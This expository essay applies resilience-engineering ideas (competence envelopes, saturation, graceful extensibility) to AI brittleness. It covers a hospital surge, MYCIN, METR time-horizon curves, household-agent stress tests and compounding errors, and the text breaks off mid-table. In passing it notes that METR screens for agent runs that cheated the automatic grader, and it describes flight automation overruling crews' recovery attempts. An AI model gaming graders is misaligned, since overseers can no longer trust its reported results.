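# Brittleness at the edge of competence in AI systems and how to detect it

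## Resilience engineering's account of failure at a boundary, and how it applies to AI

Brittleness is a rapid loss of performance when events push a system to or past the limits of what it can handle. The term comes from materials such as glass, which can carry a growing load with no visible change and then snap. AI researchers apply it to programs that do well on familiar problems but fail badly on problems only a little harder or stranger. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, studies such failures in hospitals, spaceflight, power grids and large computer services. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and machines work together, helped found the field in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, according to Increment magazine's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). The field's vocabulary is useful for AI because it distinguishes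 how much a system can handle from how it behaves as it nears that limit, which an accuracy figure does not separate.

### An emergency department under a surge

On the evening of June 27, 2015, a cloud of cornstarch exploded at a water park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan, injuring 499 people, most of whom had serious burns. In *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the night at four hospitals from admission logs and interviews with 34 staff. The Tamsui branch of Mackay Memorial Hospital, about 20 minutes' drive from the park, was the worst affected. Its emergency department had 32 beds and already held 43 patients when the first burn victim arrived, 35 minutes after the explosion. The hospital had no burn beds, and its 53 intensive care beds were on average 95% full. Over the next two hours, the number of emergency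 patients rose by about five every 15 minutes, to a peak of 88. Regular work resumed at 2 a.m., after about five hours of overload.

The staff did many things that no drill had covered. They raised an alarm to bring in colleagues from elsewhere in the building, treated less severe burns in the triage area, opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so that patients could rinse their own wounds, and sent burn patients to other hospitals. But the department was in disorder for most of the first hour, until a manager from the hospital's network arrived and reorganized the space. Across all 36 hospitals that took in victims, 15 of the 499 died, a rate that Chuang and colleagues call remarkable compared with similar disasters abroad.

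An hour before the explosion, the department at Mackay Memorial was crowded but still working. Checking whether patients were getting care would not have revealed how little spare capacity it had left.

### Rasmussen's boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) gave a general explanation for why a hospital would run so close to its limit on an ordinary evening, based on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents. He pictured people's daily choices at work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and accidents happen when work crosses it.

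Inside this space people constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Two steady pressures give these variations a direction. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work toward the boundary of acceptable performance, so Rasmussen expected a "systematic migration" toward it without anyone choosing it.

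Safety measures can hide the drift, because hazardous industries use several layers of protection and a breach of any one layer has no visible effect. Each person's real safety margin depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, which nobody sees in full. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Ship designers, cargo planners, schedulers and the crew had each made choices that saved time or money locally, and together those choices created the conditions for the accident. Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the slip that triggered it, another slip would have done so later.

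He argued that widening the margin of safety often fails because people adapt and use up the new margin, as they did with radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. If the redesign also makes the loss of control more abrupt, the "improvement" may reduce safety. He preferred to make the boundaries visible to the people working near them and to let those people practice coping there. The same pattern occurs when a company replaces its AI model with a better one, then gives the new model longer tasks and fewer reviewers. The company ends up operating as near the edge as before, and whether it is safer depends on how the new model fails.

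Rasmussen's evidence came mostly from accidents, including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. That sample leaves out organizations that drifted for years without an accident. The axes of his diagram also have no units. The model is better at explaining drift after an accident than at predicting when an accident will happen.

### Woods's envelope

Woods adapted Rasmussen's idea of a boundary, and the blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* compares the two versions. In Rasmussen's model, a single boundary matters for safety, and economic pressure pushes work toward it. Woods describes an envelope with several boundaries, much as an aircraft has a stall speed, a top speed and a maximum altitude, and crossing any of them can lead to an accident. In his model, pressure does harm by making a system behave worse once it gets near a boundary.

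Most of the terms come from Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*. The **competence envelope** is the range of conditions within which a system performs acceptably. Every system has one, because resources are finite and conditions vary. The **boundary** is the zone where the system passes from acceptable performance into another regime. It may be sharp or blurred, and it may move. Woods adds that the people responsible for a system tend to think its boundary lies farther out than it does.

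**Capacity for maneuver** means the responses a system still has available for further demands, such as free beds, rested staff and spare time. **Saturation** means current demands have used up that capacity. Mackay Memorial's intensive care unit had 53 beds at 95% occupancy, so on average fewer than three were free. In one night, the hospital received 20 patients who needed breathing tubes. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) described hospitals in these terms. Most used to be loosely coupled, so trouble in one ward had little effect on the others. A hospital that has "gone solid" has lost that slack, so trouble in any ward spreads to others.

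Woods defines brittleness in two ways. The descriptive definition is a rapid fall in performance at the boundary. The other, which he considers more useful in practice, is a lack of "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch past the boundary. But he also defines graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness. This is circular, so any system that has just collapsed will turn out to have lacked extensibility. One can avoid this problem by measuring the remaining capacity for maneuver before a collapse and comparing it with upcoming demands, a comparison Woods calls the risk of saturation. A hospital can count its beds and staff, but it is harder to say what to count for an AI model. The descriptive definition is the one that experiments on models can test, so "brittleness" has that meaning from here on.

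### The stress-strain plot

Woods and John Wreathall borrowed a diagram from materials testing to show how a system approaches its boundary. The original diagram plots the stress on a metal bar (the force per unit of cross-sectional area) against its strain (how far it has stretched relative to its original length) as a machine pulls on it. In the organizational version, stress is the demand on the system and strain is how far the system has stretched to meet it.

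At first, in the *elastic region*, the bar stretches in proportion to the pull, following σ = Eε, where σ is the stress, ε the strain and E the stiffness. When the pull stops, the bar returns to its original length. An organization in this region meets rising demand with planned responses, which Stephens, Woods and colleagues call first-order stretching in *Colliding Dilemmas*. They describe emergency departments that place some patients in beds and others in chairs, so that staff can shift quickly to the patients in beds if a surge comes. When the surge passes, the departments return to their earlier arrangement.

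Beyond its yield point, a ductile metal enters the plastic region, where it stretches much further for each added unit of stress and some of the deformation is permanent. An organization is in the equivalent region when its planned responses no longer keep up with demand. It then has to reorganize, which Stephens and colleagues call second-order adaptation. Mackay Memorial did this when it opened the meeting rooms. Reorganizing has drawbacks, since meeting rooms lack equipment and doctors called from a ward leave the ward short.

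A steel bar fractures if the load on it keeps increasing. Stephens and colleagues write that a unit that cannot reorganize enough keeps working in a risky mode, in which any added demand can grow into a cascade of disturbances. If the reorganization works, the system gains new capacity and its curve climbs again, which a steel bar's curve never does because the bar cannot add material.

A brittle material goes from the elastic region almost directly to fracture. The analogy is useful because a brittle system also lacks a middle region, and may be very strong up to the point where it breaks. It is weaker for measurement, because strain in a hospital has no natural unit. Chuang and colleagues came close to one with their index of how many patients the department accumulated per quarter of an hour. Mackay Memorial scored 5 on this index, and the least affected of the four hospitals scored 1.3.

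The stress-strain plot also differs from the graph most AI research relies on, the success curve, which plots success rate against load (the variable that makes a task harder). The stress-strain plot shows effort, which can rise while the success rate stays level.

### Three ways to break down

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, sort breakdowns into three patterns, with illustrations from urban firefighting and crisis management.

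**Decompensation** occurs when a system exhausts its capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming. At first the system compensates for the growing problem, so results look normal. When it can no longer compensate, performance drops suddenly from what seemed a healthy level. In firefighting, an incident commander who requests more crews only once the need is beyond doubt gets them too late, so good commanders avoid committing every crew. Woods names anticipation as the skill that offsets this risk. Taipei Hospital, a smaller hospital that received 30 victims of the same explosion, had no burn specialists, and its only plastic surgeon was absent that night. But a vice president had seen an early news report, and staff mobilized the surgical team before the worst came. *Coping With a Mass Casualty* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hospital's emergency space and intensive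 care beds saturated, critical supplies ran out, and clinicians came close to saturation. It attributes the hospital's ability to keep pace to anticipation and coordination between units.

**Working at cross-purposes** is a failure of coordination in which each group does what makes sense for its own job, but the system as a whole suffers. Stephens and colleagues observed an intensive care unit that delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until laboratory tests or treatments were complete. The unit may have been protecting a rule of one nurse per patient. The delay preserved the unit's capacity for maneuver by using up the emergency department's, and critically ill patients do worse when they wait. Emergency departments have responded by moving admitted patients into ward hallways without the wards' approval. One hospital had a better arrangement, in which the emergency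 department gave up one of its five treatment areas for patients awaiting a ward bed and the wards supplied the nurses. Woods calls the skill of coordinating in this way synchronizing across roles and levels.

**Getting stuck in outdated approaches** means holding on to a plan or an understanding of the world after evidence contradicts it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Before the accident, managers under schedule pressure discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries. The remedy is to learn before the failure happens.

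Telling the patterns apart matters mainly because they call for different remedies. Extra reserves help a system that is running out of responses, but they do little for one that is following the wrong plan, and a group working at cross-purposes with its neighbors may use them against those neighbors. The classification comes from case studies, though, and Woods gives no figures on how often each pattern occurs.

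### Degrading gracefully and extending gracefully

Engineers have long aimed for **graceful degradation**, a gradual, partial loss of performance as conditions worsen, while the system keeps working in much the same way. **Graceful extensibility** is the ability to extend performance past the boundary by bringing in new resources or new ways of working. The two can occur together, as they did at Mackay Memorial. The hospital degraded gracefully by covering minor burns with wet gauze and leaving fuller treatment for later, so those patients got less care, in an order that made medical sense. It also extended itself by bringing in doctors from other departments and turning meeting rooms into treatment space.

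In the interview with Increment, Woods places a "gracefully degrading mode" under robustness, meaning protection against threats that designers already understand. Extensibility is the ability to handle events they did not foresee. Woods says someone has to build this ability in advance, because creating it during a crisis is much harder. He adds that no unit can have enough of it alone, so neighboring units must notice when one of them is close to saturation and help it.

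This distinction matters in practice for AI because a smooth success curve shows only that performance degrades gracefully, not whether anyone or anything will step in as the success rate falls. Conversely, a model that fails abruptly may be tolerable in a system that brings in help shortly before the drop.

### The first AI case: expert systems

Expert systems were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the specialists' knowledge into if-then rules, which a program chained together to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. The better programs performed well on cases the rules covered.

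In his 1984 essay *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used MYCIN to show how a program can fail outside its area of competence. MYCIN was a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. McCarthy noted that the antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera first. MYCIN's rules linked organisms to drugs but did not represent the passage of time or a patient's death from dehydration.

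The MYCIN example has most of the features of Woods's account. The boundary lay where the rules ran out, and the program's output looked the same on either side. MYCIN had nothing further to try, so any extension had to come from outside, from a doctor who spotted the error or a programmer who later wrote more rules. A single case cannot show how fast performance declines. Measuring that requires varying the difficulty of many cases step by step and counting the failures.

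In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, a plenary lecture to control engineers, Woods recalled that he had warned of brittleness in autonomous systems since 1987. Others had played down the warning, arguing that the next advance in AI or control theory would remove the problem. He replies that every system has limits, whatever its technology, because resources are finite and change is constant.

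This is hard to dispute as a general statement, but it doesn't show that a limit is fixed or that performance falls steeply beyond it. The limit has moved a long way outward between MYCIN and today's language models, which respond sensibly to requests that no programmer listed. The lecture's own examples of collapse, Columbia and the failure of the Texas power system in 2021, are not cases of AI reaching the edge of its competence. Finding out whether newer AI fails more gently than older AI requires measurement.

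### What counts as load, capacity and saturation

The account applies to a model alone, to an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools), and to a team of people and AI, but its terms refer to different things in each.

| System | Load | Capacity for maneuver | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Length of the input, number of constraints, steps to work through, corruption of the input | Free context space and unused reasoning tokens | The space or the tokens run out before the work is done, or the model loses track of the task earlier |
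| Agent with tools | Number of actions, tool failures, changes in the files or websites it works on | The same, plus retries, other tools, saved notes, time and money | Recovery from errors consumes the whole budget |
| Human-AI team | Number, difficulty and pace of cases that need a person's judgment | The same, plus the reviewers' free time and skill, and colleagues they can call | Cases for human judgment arrive faster than people can clear them |

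A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text it can take into account at one time, and its reasoning tokens are the working notes it writes before it answers. Both are finite and software can count both exactly, but the counts are a poor measure of saturation. A model can be saturated because it has run out of tokens or because the task demands more than it can keep track of, and software has no direct count for the second. A hospital that runs out of beds has people waiting in the corridor, whereas a model that has lost track of a problem usually still produces an answer, often with most of its context space unused.

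Retries seem to be the easiest reserve to add, but they help a lot with a task inside the competence envelope and very little with one well outside it. Suppose an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the attempts are independent, and some test reliably recognizes a success. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. Three attempts raise the chance from 50% to about 88% when p = 0.5, but only from 2% to about 6% when p = 0.02. These assumptions are generous, because a model that has misunderstood a task tends to misunderstand it again, and many tasks have no reliable test of success.

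When people handle the cases an AI system cannot, a small decline in the system's performance can overload them. In a hypothetical office, an AI system processes 1,000 claims an hour and passes the 1% it cannot settle to staff, who receive 10 an hour and can handle 20. If a new type of claim raises that share to 3%, the AI still settles 97% of claims, a decline most dashboards would show as minor, but the staff receive 30 an hour and fall behind by 10 every hour. Although the AI has degraded gracefully, the team is saturated, and unless it adds reviewers or slows the intake, it will start to let claims through unread or leave them waiting.

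The three patterns of breakdown also apply to AI agents. An agent that spends its budget patching the results of its own earlier mistakes is decompensating, and its progress reports may look fine until the budget is gone. Agents work at cross-purposes when each retries against a shared service that is already overloaded. An agent that keeps to its first reading of a bug after several failed repairs is stuck in an outdated approach. Field evidence for the second pattern comes from aviation. The slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarize a re-analysis of eighteen aircraft incidents and accidents, in which automated systems at times counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to recover. These systems were flight automation, so the finding shows that the pattern occurs between people and machines, but not how often it occurs with language-model agents.

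Besides load, the other way to reach a boundary is **distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Even a short, simple task can fall outside the envelope if it is unlike anything in the training data. Woods's slides draw on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world their model describes but cannot tell when they are in a different one. MYCIN's tetracycline recommendation is an example. The invented office faces both problems, because the new type of claim is a distribution shift for the AI and extra load for the staff.

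### Can a model with fixed weights be resilient?

A serious objection to applying Woods's theory to AI is that it concerns units that adapt. Doctors improvise, organizations rearrange themselves, and both learn from experience. A language model in use normally has fixed weights, the numerical values set in training, and a failure does not change them. The blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes graceful extensibility as a system's ability to change itself when it faces something new. By that standard a model on its own would seem to have none, and Woods told Increment that a unit with zero extensibility is maximally brittle. On this view, the theory describes the company that runs the model, and applying it to the model is a category mistake.

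A model with fixed weights can still change its behavior during a task. It can reason for longer on a harder problem, pick up a new format from examples in its context, or drop a plan that has failed. An agent can also write a program to do a calculation that the model would get wrong unaided. Most of this is better described as using capacity for maneuver than as extending it, because training determined in advance how well the model can do these things. Writing a program comes closer to extending it, because the agent gains a resource it lacked at the start. But if the agent discards the program when the task ends, it starts the next task without that resource.

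Woods would not limit the theory to people and organizations. In his 2025 slides, he recommends adapting ahead of saturation for "all agents at all scales" and cites work on flight control as a demonstration. In that work, capacity for maneuver is how far a control surface's actuator can still move before it reaches its stop. An autopilot with fixed code can monitor that range and alert the pilot while some of it remains. So a machine can act before it saturates without learning anything, but it must be able to measure how much capacity it has left.

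The objection therefore applies to only part of the theory. The terms envelope, boundary and brittleness describe how performance responds to load, so they apply to anything with measurable performance, including a steel bar, which does not adapt, and a model with fixed weights. Models are easier to study in this way than hospitals, because a researcher can run the same model on thousands of tasks of graded difficulty without endangering anyone. Anticipation, mutual aid and learning from near misses, however, belong mostly to the surrounding system: the software that limits and restarts an agent, the staff who review its work, and the developers who retrain it.

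Woods argues in his lecture that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realize, yet fail less often than that brittleness would suggest, because people quietly fill the gaps. A model's good record in service may therefore owe much to its reviewers, and an employer who credits the model alone may remove them. Laboratory tests can also underestimate a model. One that fails abruptly with no tools and nobody to ask may do much better in a workplace that provides both.

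Unlike the actuator, a language model has no obvious gauge of how near it is to its limit. Researchers have tried to make one from the model's stated confidence and from other scores they can compute before or during a task. They judge these scores by two properties. **Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. For example, a calibrated model completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70% confidence. **Discrimination** is how well a score separates successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

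A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures, or the reverse. A model that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is well calibrated over that set of tasks, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores can't help a supervisor with time to check one task in ten choose which to check. A model that reports 99% confidence on its successes and 98% on its failures is badly overconfident but discriminates perfectly, so the supervisor could still use its scores by checking the lowest first.

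## Measuring where competence ends and how steeply it falls

To test a warning score of this kind, researchers must first know where the model's limit lies. They locate it by tracing a success curve and estimating its midpoint, which is the load at which the success rate is 50%, and how steeply the curve falls around that point.

### Tracing a success curve

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many meetings a language model can fit into a weekly timetable without a clash. The first step is to choose a load variable, here the number of meetings. Input length in tokens would be easier to count, but it often tracks difficulty poorly. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several of the most cited reports of steep decline and concluded that success fell mainly with task structure, such as the number of facts involved, rather than with the number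 of tokens.

The second step is to hold everything else fixed, including the model version, instructions, tools and token limit. This can be difficult. If the timetable always has five rooms, increasing the meetings from 10 to 50 makes the puzzle both larger and more crowded, so the researcher cannot tell which change caused a failure. Adding rooms in proportion to the meetings keeps the crowding roughly constant.

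Third, the researcher generates many timetables at each size and runs the model several times on each, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. With n independent runs and a true success rate p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, the standard error is about 20 percentage points for six runs and 5 for a hundred. Six successes out of six are weak evidence of reliability, since a model that fails one time in four still succeeds on all six about 18% of the time.

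The last two steps are to plot the success rate at each size and to fit a curve through the points. A common choice is a logistic curve on a logarithmic load scale:

p = 1 / (1 + (x/h)^b)

Here x is the load, h the midpoint and b the steepness. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/x)^b, so each doubling of the load divides the odds by 2^b. When p = 0.8, (x/h)^b = 1/4, so x = h/4^(1/b). The load at 50% success, which is h, is therefore 4^(1/b) times the load at 80%. Similarly, the load at 10% success is 81^(1/b) times the load at 90%.

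| Steepness b | 50% load ÷ 80% load | 10% load ÷ 90% load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 6,561 |
| 0.86 | 5 | about 165 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.25 |

A model's success rate falls from 90% to 10% with a quarter more load when b = 20, but the same fall requires about 165 times the load when b = 0.86.

### When a decline counts as abrupt

Whether a decline is "abrupt" depends on the load scale, the grid spacing and the scoring rule, so a report that uses the word must state all three. For example, a curve with b = 0.86 and a midpoint of two hours looks gradual on an axis where each step doubles the length of the task, because success takes more than seven steps to fall from 90% to 10%. On an axis marked in equal hours from 0 to 26, the same curve seems to drop sharply and then flatten out, because the fall from 90% to 50% takes up less than the first tenth of the width.

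The spacing between tested loads limits how precisely a researcher can locate a drop in performance and measure its steepness. If a model succeeds 95% of the time with 10 meetings, 90% with 100 and 5% with 1,000, it may decline gradually after 100 meetings or collapse between 300 and 301, and the researcher can't tell which from these results. Sparse testing also occurs in influential work. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* criticized the best-known measurements of AI agents for having only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models' limits lay in 2025.

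The scoring rule can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. Suppose the quality of the model's timetables, on a scale of 100, falls evenly from 90 to 50 as the number of meetings rises from 20 to 60. If the pass mark is 70, every timetable with up to 40 meetings passes and every larger one fails, so the pass rate falls from 100% to zero just past 40 meetings. Requiring every part of a long answer to be right also steepens the curve, because small chances of error compound.

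One practical way to judge steepness is to measure how much success a model loses when the load changes by the amount it typically changes in use. For a company that doubles the length of its agent's tasks every few months, that amount is one doubling. Starting from 50%, one doubling lowers success to about 36% for a model with b = 0.86 and to 3% for a model with b = 5.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known success curves for AI agents. The curves plot an agent's success rate against the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

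METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, checks for runs in which the agent cheated the automatic grader, and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so a programmer who already knew the code would often be faster.

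tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A ratio of exactly 5 between the two would give b ≈ 0.86, and GPT-5's ratio of about 5.5 gives b ≈ 0.81. On this curve, a fall from 90% to 10% spans a 220-fold range of task lengths. Extended to 99% success, the curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. So a business that needs 99% reliability can learn little from the two-hour figure.

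The same post gives OpenAI's earlier model o3 horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, for a ratio of 4.6 and b ≈ 0.91. By this measure o3 was slightly more brittle than GPT-5, but the difference may be noise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. On 11 of 12 measures, curves with one steepness shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate steepness for each model. METR's data therefore give little basis for calling one model more brittle than another, although they clearly separate the midpoints of old and new models.

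Midpoints have become harder to measure as models have improved. A fit determines a midpoint well only if the test suite has enough tasks on both sides of it. When METR (2026) introduced a larger version of its suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were still beyond the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

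METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is more than 15 times GPT-5's, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

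Human time is an imperfect load scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would leave b unchanged, because the 50% and 80% horizons would move by the same factor. Random errors in the times of individual tasks do affect b. They flatten the curve by mixing easier and harder tasks at each point on the scale.

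Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time hardly predicts how difficult the task is for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement. A flat stretch of the success curve in the 2-to-30-minute range is a sign that human time is a poor load variable there, not that the model degrades gracefully.

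### How an average can hide a cliff

In a hypothetical test, a researcher can adjust the length of ten kinds of task. The model always completes the first kind up to a length of 1 minute and always fails beyond that. The limit is 2 minutes for the second kind, 4 for the third, and so on up to 512 minutes for the tenth. The model fails suddenly on each kind, but its average success rate over all ten drops by only 10 percentage points with each doubling of length. The average is 80% for lengths between 2 and 4 minutes and 50% for lengths between 16 and 32. The lengths in the second range are 8 times those in the first, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.67, so the average curve is gentler than GPT-5's even though the model fails suddenly on every kind of task.

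The load at which the model fails, measured on the logarithmic scale, can be treated as a random quantity. If all tasks have curves of the same shape on this scale, its variance across the benchmark equals the variance within a single task plus the variance of the tasks' midpoints. A steep benchmark curve requires both to be small, so it is good evidence that performance falls steeply on individual tasks and at similar loads. A gentle benchmark curve can come from gentle task curves, from steep ones with widely spread midpoints, or from a mix of the two.

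In METR's data, success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, largely because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for the AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run of each task, six runs would have all had the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 AI models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, whereas the standard statistical model, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%.

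The pattern also makes retries less useful. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, allowing three attempts per task raises the overall success rate from 50% to only about 63%, compared with 88% when every task has a 50% chance of success on each attempt.

None of this proves that performance drops sharply as a single task gets longer. Each METR task has a fixed length, so nobody has lengthened one until GPT-5 failed at it. A task that the model always fails may require knowledge the model would lack even if the task were shorter. To measure how performance on one kind of task changes with length, a researcher needs puzzles that can be extended one step at a time under the same rules.

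A smooth curve is a reasonable forecast for someone who gives a model thousands of varied tasks like those in the benchmark. A slowly growing share of the tasks will fail as they get longer. Someone who keeps extending a single project can't count on such a gradual decline, and may see no failures at all until the project passes the length at which the model abruptly starts to fail on it.

### A stress test for household agents

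METR's curves show only the success rate. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, tries to quantify Woods's graceful extensibility. The researchers tested ten designs for embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a physical or simulated body, on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding objects and carrying them to another room. They then disturbed the physical surroundings, the objects and the wording of the instructions, varying the severity λ from 0 to 1.

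For each family of tasks and each severity, five ratios each compare an agent's performance with a minimum standard. They cover task progress, completion of the task's conditions, the extra work needed to get back on course after a disturbance, stability and safety violations. A ratio below 1 means the agent fell short of that standard. The agent's margin is the average of its few lowest ratios, minus 1. Its stress capacity, λ*, is the largest severity at which the margin is still zero or more.

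| Agent design | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stress capacity λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

CoPAL, Reflexion and SMART-LLM have almost the same success rate, but CoPAL tolerates twice as much stress as SMART-LLM and recovers with about a fifth of the effort Reflexion needs. No design was best on every measure. The researchers also modified an agent so that it would stop waiting or repeating itself in difficult situations. Its completion rate in the stress tests rose from 83% to 92%, but its recovery effort nearly tripled. An agent can thus maintain its results under stress by working much harder, the pattern that precedes decompensation.

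The stress capacity depends heavily on how the researchers defined "acceptable". CycleVLA scores 0.72 although it fails more than three quarters of its tasks. Because the margin averages at least two ratios, a high ratio can offset a low one. If the two lowest are 0.8 for safety and 1.3 for progress, their average is 1.05, and the agent counts as acceptable despite breaching the safety standard. The definition also takes the largest λ with a nonnegative margin, so an agent that fails at medium severity but happens to pass at a higher severity is scored at the higher one.

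In Woods's terms, λ* is closer to the location of a boundary than to graceful extensibility. It marks the point where performance stops being acceptable, but it doesn't measure how fast performance falls beyond that point or whether the agent can bring in new resources. Measuring extensibility would mean comparing runs where the agent can call for help with runs where it can't, as one can with a team of people and AI. The study compared three small language models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B) and found similar profiles, but its ranking of designs may not hold for agents built on today's much stronger models.

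### Envelopes with many dimensions

A success curve follows only one line through the competence envelope, and the same model can have very different limits along other lines. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In the November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

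A single index can hide differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall capability index from the research group Epoch AI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164.

A model's limits depend on the conditions it works under as well as on the subject. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out its reasoning, and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between half an hour and a working week is too large to come from the choice of tasks alone. Testing the model on tasks of different lengths only with reasoning switched on would miss this limit.

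Real workplaces differ from benchmarks in many ways at once. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's 80% horizons with the task lengths that models handle in research inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the projections were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap may come from the projections, which estimate horizons from other benchmark scores. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

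Limits can also interact. Suppose a model can handle clean tasks of up to 8 hours, and very short tasks with up to 40% of the input corrupted, and that length and corruption both use the same capacity. If L is the length in hours and c the percentage corrupted, the model succeeds when L/8 + c/40 is at most 1. Sweeping length and corruption separately gives limits of 8 hours and 40%. A 5-hour task with 20% corruption is within both limits, but the sum is 1.125, so the model fails.

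Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Six load variables with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, and testing each 20 times would take 312,500 runs. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest limiting the problem to what they call a patch, a particular deployment with fixed kinds of input, users, sources of knowledge, grading standards and length of workflow. They expect failures within a patch to fall into a small number of recurring types, but treat this as a modeling assumption. If any of those conditions changes, new types of failure may appear, and the old success curve may no longer apply.

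## How small error rates compound into sudden failure

An agent that seldom makes mistakes can still fail most of its long tasks, even when every input is of a familiar kind, because there are many chances to make a mistake in a long task. **Compounding** is the accumulation of small chances of failure when every step or condition must succeed. It can turn a slight drop in a model's accuracy into a steep drop in the share of tasks it completes.

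### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an agent has to enter n invoices into a ledger, and a single wrong entry spoils the accounts. The chance of a correct ledger is the product of the chances that each entry is right given that all the earlier ones were. If every entry has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, this product is p^n.

| Success rate per step | Success rate over 40 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
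|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 693 |
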